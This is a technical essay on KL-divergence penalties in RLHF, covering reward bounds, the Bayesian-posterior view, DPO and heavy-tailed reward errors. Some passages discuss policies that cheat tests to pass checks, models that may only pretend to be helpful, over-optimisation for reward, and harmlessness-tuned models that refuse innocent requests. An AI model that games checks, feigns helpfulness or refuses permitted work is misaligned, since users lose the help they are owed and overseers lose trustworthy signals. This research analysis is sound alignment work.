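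The penalty cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong text. In the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it in response to any prompt, even an innocent one. The text was coherent, and the team noticed the problem only after training had finished.

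### Holding the divergence at a target

To hold a run at a target divergence, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that updates $\beta$ by this rule:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the target is 8 nats and the measured divergence is 8.8, the relative error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 9.6 nats or more, the clipping limits the rise to 2%. Below the target, $\beta$ falls in the same way. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates, so one noisy measurement can't change the penalty per nat by much.

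The runs with the 8-nat target trained a small GPT-2 model on the review classifier's score. The team compared optimising that score directly with optimising a reward model fitted to simulated human choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the learned reward worked nearly as well. Fixing the divergence made the comparison fair, because neither method could score higher just by moving further from the reference. In the tasks that people judged, the target was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. People preferred models trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model 88% of the time for cheerful continuations and 86% for descriptive ones.

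Ziegler and colleagues also estimated the highest reward available at each divergence. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, which approximates the best possible policy. After two million training continuations, their trained policies had a clearly lower reward than this optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the reward kept rising and the text became less natural. Estimating the optimum there would have taken too many samples, which is consistent with a divergence of $k$ nats being equivalent to keeping one response in $e^k$.

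### The most reward that a divergence allows

When the reward has a normal distribution, the trade-off has a simple formula. Suppose that for one prompt the reference model's responses have scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best policy at a given $\beta$ multiplies the density of each score by $e^{r/\beta}$, and completing the square gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

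The new scores are also normal with the same spread, but their mean is higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$. Two normal distributions with equal spread and means $g$ apart have a KL divergence of $g^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Solving for $g$ gives the gain in average reward:

$$g = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

| Gain in average reward | KL needed (nats) | KL for the last σ of gain | β that gives this gain when σ = 1 |
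|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2σ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 3σ | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 4σ | 8.0 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 5σ | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0.20 |

A gain of two standard deviations in reward takes two nats, while a gain of four takes eight. At each point on this curve, $\beta$ is the reward that one more nat would add, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ is accepting a smaller gain from each additional nat.

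Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is an upper bound for a wider class of rewards, whatever the training method. The condition is that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, meaning that for some $\sigma$ and every number $\lambda$

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda (r - \mu)}\right] \le \frac{\lambda^2 \sigma^2}{2}$$

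A normal distribution satisfies this with equality. Other distributions satisfy it if their extreme values become rare at least about as fast as those of some normal distribution.

The proof uses the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Take any policy $\pi$ and any positive $\lambda$, and compare $\pi$ with the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{\lambda r}$. Writing out that divergence and setting it at or above zero gives

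$$\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu\big) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda (r - \mu)}\right]$$

Replacing the last term with its upper bound and dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the gain is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The average gain over many prompts satisfies the same bound, with $\mathrm{KL}$ and $\sigma^2$ replaced by their averages.

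Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on how the reference model's scores are distributed. A reference model with a fatter upper tail of scores would allow a larger gain. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, for instance, a KL of 8 nats could raise the average by about 10.4 standard deviations instead of 4.

### The square-root pattern in training runs

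Bai and colleagues had already seen this pattern. They trained policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and plotted the reward-model score against the square root of the KL divergence. The curves were roughly straight and roughly parallel across model sizes. They guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward, and Mroueh's result confirms a bound of that shape for sub-Gaussian scores.

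Bai and colleagues explained the straight line differently. KL divergence is at its minimum when the two models are identical, so for a small change in the policy it grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, and hence to the square root of the KL. They inferred that most of their training stayed in this small-change range. But a normally distributed reward gives the same straight line at any distance from the base model, so the line alone is not enough to establish that the change was small.

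The KL penalty contributed little to the pattern. Their coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 moves the predicted chance that a labeller prefers a response from 50% to 52.5%. They remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary.

An exact expression for the gain has since appeared. For the best policy at a given $\beta$, the log-likelihood ratio of a response is $r/\beta$ minus a constant. Its average under the tuned model is the reverse KL, and its average under the reference is minus the forward KL. Subtracting one from the other gives

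$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

For a normally distributed reward, each of the two divergences is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ and the exact expression reduces to the square-root law, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in presenting the exact expression as disproving the law. Its advantage over the law is that it needs no assumption about the reward's distribution. A developer can also estimate it before training, by scoring and reweighting samples from the reference model. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of $\beta$ needed more.

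The Apple team used this method to compare best-of-$n$ with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, on summarisation and on safe responses to harmful prompts. Best-of-$n$ came close to the limit at every divergence. Calculation gives a similar result for a normally distributed reward, where the best of 1,000 samples averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and the limit at the same divergence, 5.91 nats, is 3.44. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, even after a wide search over training settings. With such methods, a developer can use much of the budget for little gain in reward. But the estimates used 10,000 samples per prompt, and reweighting that many samples cannot represent a divergence above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so they are of little use for judging longer runs.

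### Limiting the reward model's error

Mroueh's inequality holds for any quantity that depends on the response, and the case for a budget is strongest when the quantity is the reward model's error, the proxy reward minus the gold reward. If this error is sub-Gaussian under the reference model with constant $s$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\text{error}]\big| \le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

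With $s = 0.5$, the average error can grow by at most 1 unit of reward at 2 nats and at most 2 units at 8 nats. A developer who can tolerate 1 unit of extra error therefore has a budget of 2 nats. The bound holds for every policy within that distance, including ones that exploit flaws nobody has thought of.

The inequality does not explain why over-optimisation happens. If the proxy reward is normally distributed and the policy is the best for its divergence, the proxy gains $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ and the error grows by at most $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The gold reward then gains at least $(\sigma - s)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which rises with the divergence as long as $s$ is smaller than $\sigma$. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward eventually fell, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. Mroueh derives a bound that allows for a fall, but it assumes that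 the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount at least proportional to a KL divergence, which describes the fall more than it explains it.

The constant $s$ is also hard to measure. Suppose the reward model scores one response in a million 10 points too high and all the others correctly. The error has a standard deviation of 0.01, and using that as $s$ would limit the average error to 0.014 points at 1 nat. But a divergence of 1 nat can make a one-in-a-million response appear 9.5% of the time, which gives an average error of 0.95 points. The smallest $s$ that satisfies the definition is about 1.9, but a sample of 10,000 responses from the reference would probably not include the error. If the error is heavy-tailed, no finite $s$ exists and the bound fails.

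The argument for a budget also depends on the reward model being reliable on the reference model's responses. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons of responses that came almost entirely from models with 52 billion parameters, so their smallest policies' responses were already unlike that data before reinforcement learning began. Those policies still improved, though their training was less stable.

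A single KL budget may also be too loose for some kinds of prompt and too tight for others. In one of Bai and colleagues' runs, scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers rose to the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, while scores on ordinary requests stayed well within it. They concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness. Many of their earlier policies had answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as to seek therapy. A tighter limit on the average divergence would have reduced this over-optimisation, but it would also have held back helpfulness, which still had room to improve.

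Developers can increase the budget by improving the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues collected new human comparisons from the policy as it trained, which mattered for summarisation but not for the simpler style tasks. Bai and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons from their latest policies and retrained the reward model. When the datasets were the same size, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on a mixture that included these newer comparisons. Developers can also average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using the proxy then shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models, assuming that the models' errors cancel on average. This assumption excludes errors that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

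### Caps, penalties and early stopping

Developers can limit the divergence with a cap, a penalty or early stopping. With a cap, they maximise the reward while keeping the average KL below $\Delta$. With a penalty, they choose its coefficient $\beta$ and accept whatever divergence results. As Mroueh notes, the best policy has the same form in both cases, because for each cap there is a $\beta$ that gives the same divergence. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a cap of 8 nats and a penalty with $\beta = \sigma/4$ give the same policy.

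A fixed penalty and a cap differ when the developer misjudges the reward's scale. At a fixed $\beta$, the divergence of the best policy is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so doubling the spread of the reward model's scores would raise a divergence of 8 nats to 32. A cap of 8 nats would prevent this increase. Ziegler and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling each reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. However, a penalty keeps the policy from diverging further when doing so would add little reward, while the best policy under a cap diverges up to the limit as long as the proxy can still rise at all. Their controller behaves more like a cap, but it also pushes the policy up to the target divergence, because it lowers $\beta$ whenever the divergence is below the target.

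With early stopping, the developer trains with a weak penalty or none and stops when the measured divergence reaches a limit. This is simple, but the resulting policy depends on the path training took and may not be the best one at that divergence. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a standard run in which the divergence rose too far and then came back down as training converged. A stopping rule could have ended that run while the divergence was too high.

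Choosing a limit from past runs is also harder than it would be if real results followed the smooth formulas. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient and plotted the final reward against the final divergence. The reward did not rise steadily with divergence, apparently because of noise in training, so one run at each setting is not a reliable basis for choosing a limit. A developer with enough human comparisons could instead stop training when the scores from a held-out reward model begin to differ from those of the reward model used for training, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. This would test the reward model's reliability directly, but it would miss any mistakes that both models share.

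## The view that the base model is a prior and fine-tuning is Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argue that the KL penalty does more than guard against errors in the reward, because maximising even a perfect reward without it would ruin a language model. In their view, the penalty turns fine-tuning into Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior, which is the prior updated on that evidence.

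### Distribution collapse

Without a penalty, the objective is just the average reward. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best policy assigns all its probability to the top-scoring response. If several responses tie for the top score, an optimal policy can divide its probability among them in any way, but it assigns zero to every other response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse.

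Suppose a reward scores bedtime stories perfectly. The second-best story may be almost as good as the best, but the optimal policy always tells the best one, so a child who asks every night hears the same story. The reward scores one response at a time, so it doesn't penalise repetition. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a developer who wants exactly half of a model's texts to mention women. No such reward can express this goal, because any one text either mentions a woman or doesn't, and balance is a property of the whole distribution.

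Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarisation, where a single best output might seem enough. They say that the distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. Procedures that use the whole distribution, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, can do much better. This argument is weaker for a policy that has found the best answer to a mathematics problem.

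They also cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising a reward made text less fluent and less varied. These studies can't isolate the effect of collapse, because their rewards were imperfect. The loss of fluency suggests that the rewards gave high scores to bad writing, since the text that a perfect reward scores highest would be well written. The claim about perfect rewards therefore depends more on the mathematics than on these results.

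### Deriving the posterior

With the KL penalty, the best policy is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, often called the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that this policy is the best, take any policy $\pi$ and write out its divergence from $\pi^*$ for one prompt:

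$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log Z(x)\right]$$

The first term averages to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

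The left side is the penalised objective. On the right, $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The tilted distribution $\pi^*$ is therefore the only optimum, where the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. This proof comes from Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, who note that Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimum in 2019 without deriving it.

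The optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior multiplied by a likelihood and divided by a normalising constant. The prior is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the likelihood is $e^{r/\beta}$ and the constant is $Z$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley assume that rewards are never positive, because a likelihood is a probability and can't exceed one. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this, and it changes $Z$ but not the policy. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

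Suppose that responses A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, have rewards 0, 1 and 5.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 4.97 | 4.53 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.61 |

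A developer could produce the row for $\beta = 1$ without training. With 5 subtracted from each reward, the likelihoods are 0.0067 for A, 0.018 for B and 1 for C. A program that samples from the reference model and keeps each response with probability equal to its likelihood keeps about one sample in 56, and 56% of the samples it keeps are C.

The odds between two responses change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is their difference in reward. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of C against A rise 148-fold, from 1:90 to about 1.6:1. A response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.31 at $\beta = 2$, 0.97 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.70 at $\beta = 0.5$. B therefore becomes more likely at $\beta = 2$, hardly changes at $\beta = 1$, and almost disappears at $\beta = 0.5$.

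At $\beta = 0.5$ the model already writes C almost every time, and the divergence is close to its ceiling of $-\log 0.01 = 4.61$ nats. Korbak, Perez and Buckley say the penalty preserves the original model's variety, but it does so only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to the differences in reward. With a small penalty, A and B keep some probability, so the policy has not formally collapsed, but a user couldn't tell it from one that has.

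### The divergence from the posterior

The derivation contains two KL divergences from the trained policy. One is the penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Maximising the penalised objective minimises the other, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which measures how far the policy still is from the posterior. In the example, at $\beta = 1$:

| Policy (A, B, C) | KL from the reference | KL from the posterior | Penalised objective |
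|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Tuned model of the first section (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 3.30 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Mostly B (0.08, 0.92, 0) | 1.94 | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Posterior (0.34, 0.09, 0.56) | 1.95 | 0 | 0.97 |

The policy that mostly writes B has almost the same divergence from the reference as the posterior does, yet it is the worst policy in the table and the posterior is the best possible. The tuned model has moved too far from the reference for $\beta = 1$, since it writes C 80% of the time instead of 56%, but it is still much closer to the posterior than the reference is. A developer who measures only the KL from the reference can't detect these differences.

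Computing the KL from the posterior would require $Z$, a sum over every possible response, which Rafailov and colleagues say takes a lot of computation even to estimate. Training doesn't need $Z$, because $\log Z$ is a constant. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference. When they can't compute a posterior, they approximate it with a simpler distribution, which they adjust to lower its KL divergence from the posterior.

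If a neural network cannot represent the posterior exactly, the direction of the divergence affects which approximation it learns. The KL from the policy to the posterior is a reverse KL, which penalises the policy little for leaving out some outputs that are likely under the posterior. Generative distributional control, a method from Korbak's co-authors at Naver Labs, minimises the forward KL instead. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), cites a comparison in which the two directions produced different trade-offs between alignment and variety.

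### Updating twice

The Bayesian view also gives a loose interpretation of $\beta$, in which a smaller value means a stronger update. Halving $\beta$ squares the likelihood, which has the same effect as updating twice on the same evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), removing the penalty altogether amounts to an infinitely strong update.

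A developer can therefore reach the posterior for $\beta = 0.5$ in two steps, by training to the optimum at $\beta = 1$, then making the result the new reference and training to the optimum at $\beta = 1$ again. In the example, the two steps have divergences of 1.95 and 0.53 nats, but the final policy's divergence from the original reference is 4.53 nats, because KL divergences don't add like distances.

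Korbak recommends treating alignment as a series of updates, such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting, in which each posterior becomes the next prior. Each update should then bring new evidence. A second round of reinforcement learning with the same reward model adds none, and it counts any errors in that reward model twice.

### Sampling from the posterior without training

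Korbak, Perez and Buckley value the Bayesian view mainly because it separates defining the distribution a model should have from finding a way to sample from it. To stop a chatbot from swearing, for instance, a developer could first define the target as the reference model with every response that contains a swear word removed. They could then train a policy towards this target or filter the reference model's samples. If the chatbot behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and the two faults need different fixes.

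*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that developers can use only through a company's interface and can't retrain. The frozen model is the prior, and it makes several parallel attempts at a task such as buying a described item in a simulated shop. A small separate network, trained on earlier attempts, estimates the reward each unfinished attempt will lead to. At some steps, the program drops weak attempts and duplicates promising ones, using weights that would give samples from the posterior if the estimates were exact and the number of attempts unlimited.

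The method did better than prompting on three sets of tasks and, with enough attempts, better than GRPO, which updates a model's parameters. But the small network predicts ordinary future reward instead of the logarithm of an exponential average the derivation calls for, and Hwang and colleagues may keep only the best attempt at the end. The results are therefore good evidence that guided search works but weaker evidence that the outputs follow the posterior.

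### The log-likelihood ratio as a reward

Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so at the optimum $\beta$ times the log-likelihood ratio equals the reward up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward of a policy. Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. The tuned model with probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 is the optimum at $\beta = 1$ for rewards of 0, 2.30 and 6.58, even if nobody specified those rewards.

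Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It begins from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Because only the difference matters, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels when the implicit reward replaces $r$. The policy can then learn directly from pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, by minimising

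$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model in the example predicts that a person would prefer C to A 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same probabilities give a prediction of 66%. A smaller $\beta$ therefore requires a larger change in the model to fit the same preferences.

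DPO never computes a KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. But the loss depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons. Suppose people compare A with B and never see C, and their choices imply a reward difference of 1 in favour of B. At $\beta = 1$, both of the policies below fit those choices perfectly:

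| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.778 | 0.212 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 4.50 |

The two models have the same DPO loss, although their KL divergences from the base model differ by a factor of more than 60. DPO is equivalent to the penalised objective when the comparisons cover everything the model might write, but real datasets cover only a tiny part of that. Whether DPO also over-optimises is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

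Rafailov and colleagues compared the reward that training methods reached at a given KL divergence, using 22 runs in which models learned to write positive film reviews and a classifier served as the true reward. DPO had a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. PPO therefore must not have reached its posterior.

### Equally rewarded responses keep their ratio

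If two responses have the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels from their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \quad \text{when } r(x,y_1) = r(x,y_2)$$

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this known result to training in which a program checks the answers and accepts some wrong ones. If an honest solution and a cheating one both pass the check, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as under the reference model, for every $\beta$.

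Suppose the reference model solves a programming task honestly 6% of the time, passes the tests by cheating 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy passes 93% of the time, with honest solutions in 70% of its responses and cheating in 23%. Cheating is about twelve times as common as in the reference model, but it still makes up a quarter of passing responses. An evaluation would therefore show a sharp rise in cheating if it measured the share of all responses, but no change if it measured the share of passing ones.

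Pooling results across prompts can change even that share. If training raises the pass rate most on prompts where cheating was already common, those prompts make up more of the total, so the pooled share rises even though the share on each prompt stays the same. In Li, Pandey and Chen's small test environment, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points, so they calculate the share for each prompt and then average.

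The result describes the optimum, but ordinary training doesn't preserve the ratio along the way. Li and colleagues show that when a policy with separate parameters for each prompt is trained only to increase the average reward, the more probable of two equally rewarded responses becomes even more probable relative to the other. In a real network, updates on one prompt also change the answers to others, and in their experiments this could make cheating either more or less common. The ratio under the reference model is therefore a baseline for measuring the effects of training, but a poor predictor of where a run without a strong penalty will end.

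### What kind of evidence the reward is

In ordinary Bayesian inference, someone observes data and calculates how probable it would be under each hypothesis. Here the statement that the response is optimal takes the place of the data. The developer assumes this statement rather than observing it, and defines its probability as $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues themselves say that $\beta$ has no clear meaning. People's comparisons of responses are real observations, but developers use them to fit a reward model and then treat its single best estimate as exact.

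Including the reward model's uncertainty in the likelihood would make the policy favour uncertain responses over certain ones with the same average reward, whereas a developer worried about errors in the reward would want to mark uncertain responses down. Suppose a response is equally likely to deserve a reward of 5 or −1, an average of 2. At $\beta = 1$, its average likelihood is the same as that of a response known to deserve 4.3, because the exponential gives far more weight to the high value.

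The Bayesian view treats the reward as evidence, so if the reward is wrong, even exact inference gives a posterior based on wrong evidence. More accurate inference doesn't help, because a policy closer to the posterior follows the mistaken reward more closely. When a sign error reversed the reward in Ziegler and colleagues' work, the model produced explicit text, which is roughly what the posterior for the reversed reward contains. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that reward models are imperfect and that policies exploit their flaws, but they take the reward as given in their argument. A Bayesian who distrusts the reward can give it less weight by raising $\beta$, but still has to decide how far to trust it, as does a developer choosing a KL budget.

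Every policy with positive probabilities is a posterior for some implicit reward, so the claim that a fine-tuned model is a Bayesian update of its base model can't be false on its own. It becomes testable only if the developer fixes the reward and $\beta$ before training and then checks whether training reaches the corresponding posterior.

Some well-known runs fail that test badly. Bai and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001 on a scale where a reward difference of 0.1 barely affects which response people prefer. At the optimum, that difference would multiply the odds between two responses by $e^{100}$, so the model would write almost nothing but its top-scoring answer to each prompt. The policies they trained were useful assistants, which suggests that their responses stayed varied because training ended long before the optimum. The Bayesian view describes that optimum, so it is of little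 help in predicting the policy that such a run produces.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also support their view by comparing methods. They argue that reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes models degenerate, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well, so divergence minimisation must account for the success. Their claim about reinforcement learning was a fair summary in 2022. But Li, Pandey and Chen note that developers who train on checkable answers now often use little or no KL penalty, and if that training works, the penalty can't be what makes reinforcement learning succeed in general.

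They also concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$ and doesn't explain why reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The square-root relationship now has a partial explanation, because when rewards are normally distributed, the posteriors at different values of $\beta$ follow it exactly. But a policy partway through training need not be any of those posteriors.

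### Whether the tuned model still predicts text

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues apply the Bayesian view to safety. They regard a pre-trained model as a predictor of text and ask what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns it into. It could remain a predictor that has updated on a condition, such as that the text is helpful. It could also become an agent that pursues its own goal and produces helpful text only because training rewards it. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judge it plausible but uncertain. They argue that if the mathematical result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

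Korbak distinguishes the theorem that the optimum is a conditioned version of the base model from the hypothesis about what trained networks do. The theorem doesn't settle the hypothesis, because its derivation considers only the probabilities of responses, and a predictor and a deceptive agent could assign the same probabilities. He still sees a safety benefit in the prior itself. Developers can never be sure that a reward is right, and human text contains much unstated information about what people want, so a model that stays close to that text may act in ways people can understand.

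Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model has updated on. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training for helpfulness could lead the model to predict a very helpful AI or an AI that is pretending to be helpful. If both earn the same rewards, the ratio of their probabilities in the posterior is the same as under the base model, and more training on the same reward can't change that ratio.

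There is also evidence that trained models depart from the Bayesian limit. Fine-tuned models often settle on one way of earning a high reward and stop using others that would earn as much. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocent requests. In the Bayesian posterior, equally rewarded alternatives would keep the ratio they had in the base model. One proposed explanation is that pre-training minimises a forward KL divergence and fine-tuning a reverse one, so only pre-training pushes the model to cover everything that people say.

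They recommend using the logarithm of a human's probability estimate as the reward, so that it corresponds to a real likelihood, or at least setting bounds on the reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ is at least 1, and the tilted distribution can make no response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the limit is 148, so a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million responses can appear at most about once in 6,700. As with best-of-$n$, the limit holds for every response separately, but it applies only at the optimum and weakens quickly as $\beta$ falls, reaching 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$.

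## The view that KL is the wrong distance for limiting reward errors

When rewards have no upper limit, a KL penalty may not limit how much reward a policy can gain from errors in the reward model. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so it stays small when a response becomes far more likely but remains rare. If the reward model mistakenly gives such a response an enormous score, the average reward can rise steeply while the divergence barely increases.

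Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed this weakness in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error, and prove that the result of training depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential:

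$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\, P(r > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

A power law such as $P(r > t) = 1/t^2$ is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their first theorem concerns a reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference model. However high a target for the average reward, and however small a limit on the KL divergence, some distribution meets both. To construct it, choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping the relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. The rewards above $t$ then add at least $c$ to the average, apart from a correction that vanishes as $t$ grows. The divergence is at most about

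$$\frac{c}{t}\, \log \frac{1}{P(r > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm equals $t$ and the KL divergence stays near $c$.

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t (c = 10) | KL if P(r > t) = 1/t² (nats) | KL if P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
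| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 20 under the power-law tail and by about 10 under the exponential tail. Under the exponential tail, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats to raise the average reward by 10, and it can reach that minimum by reweighting all the rewards.

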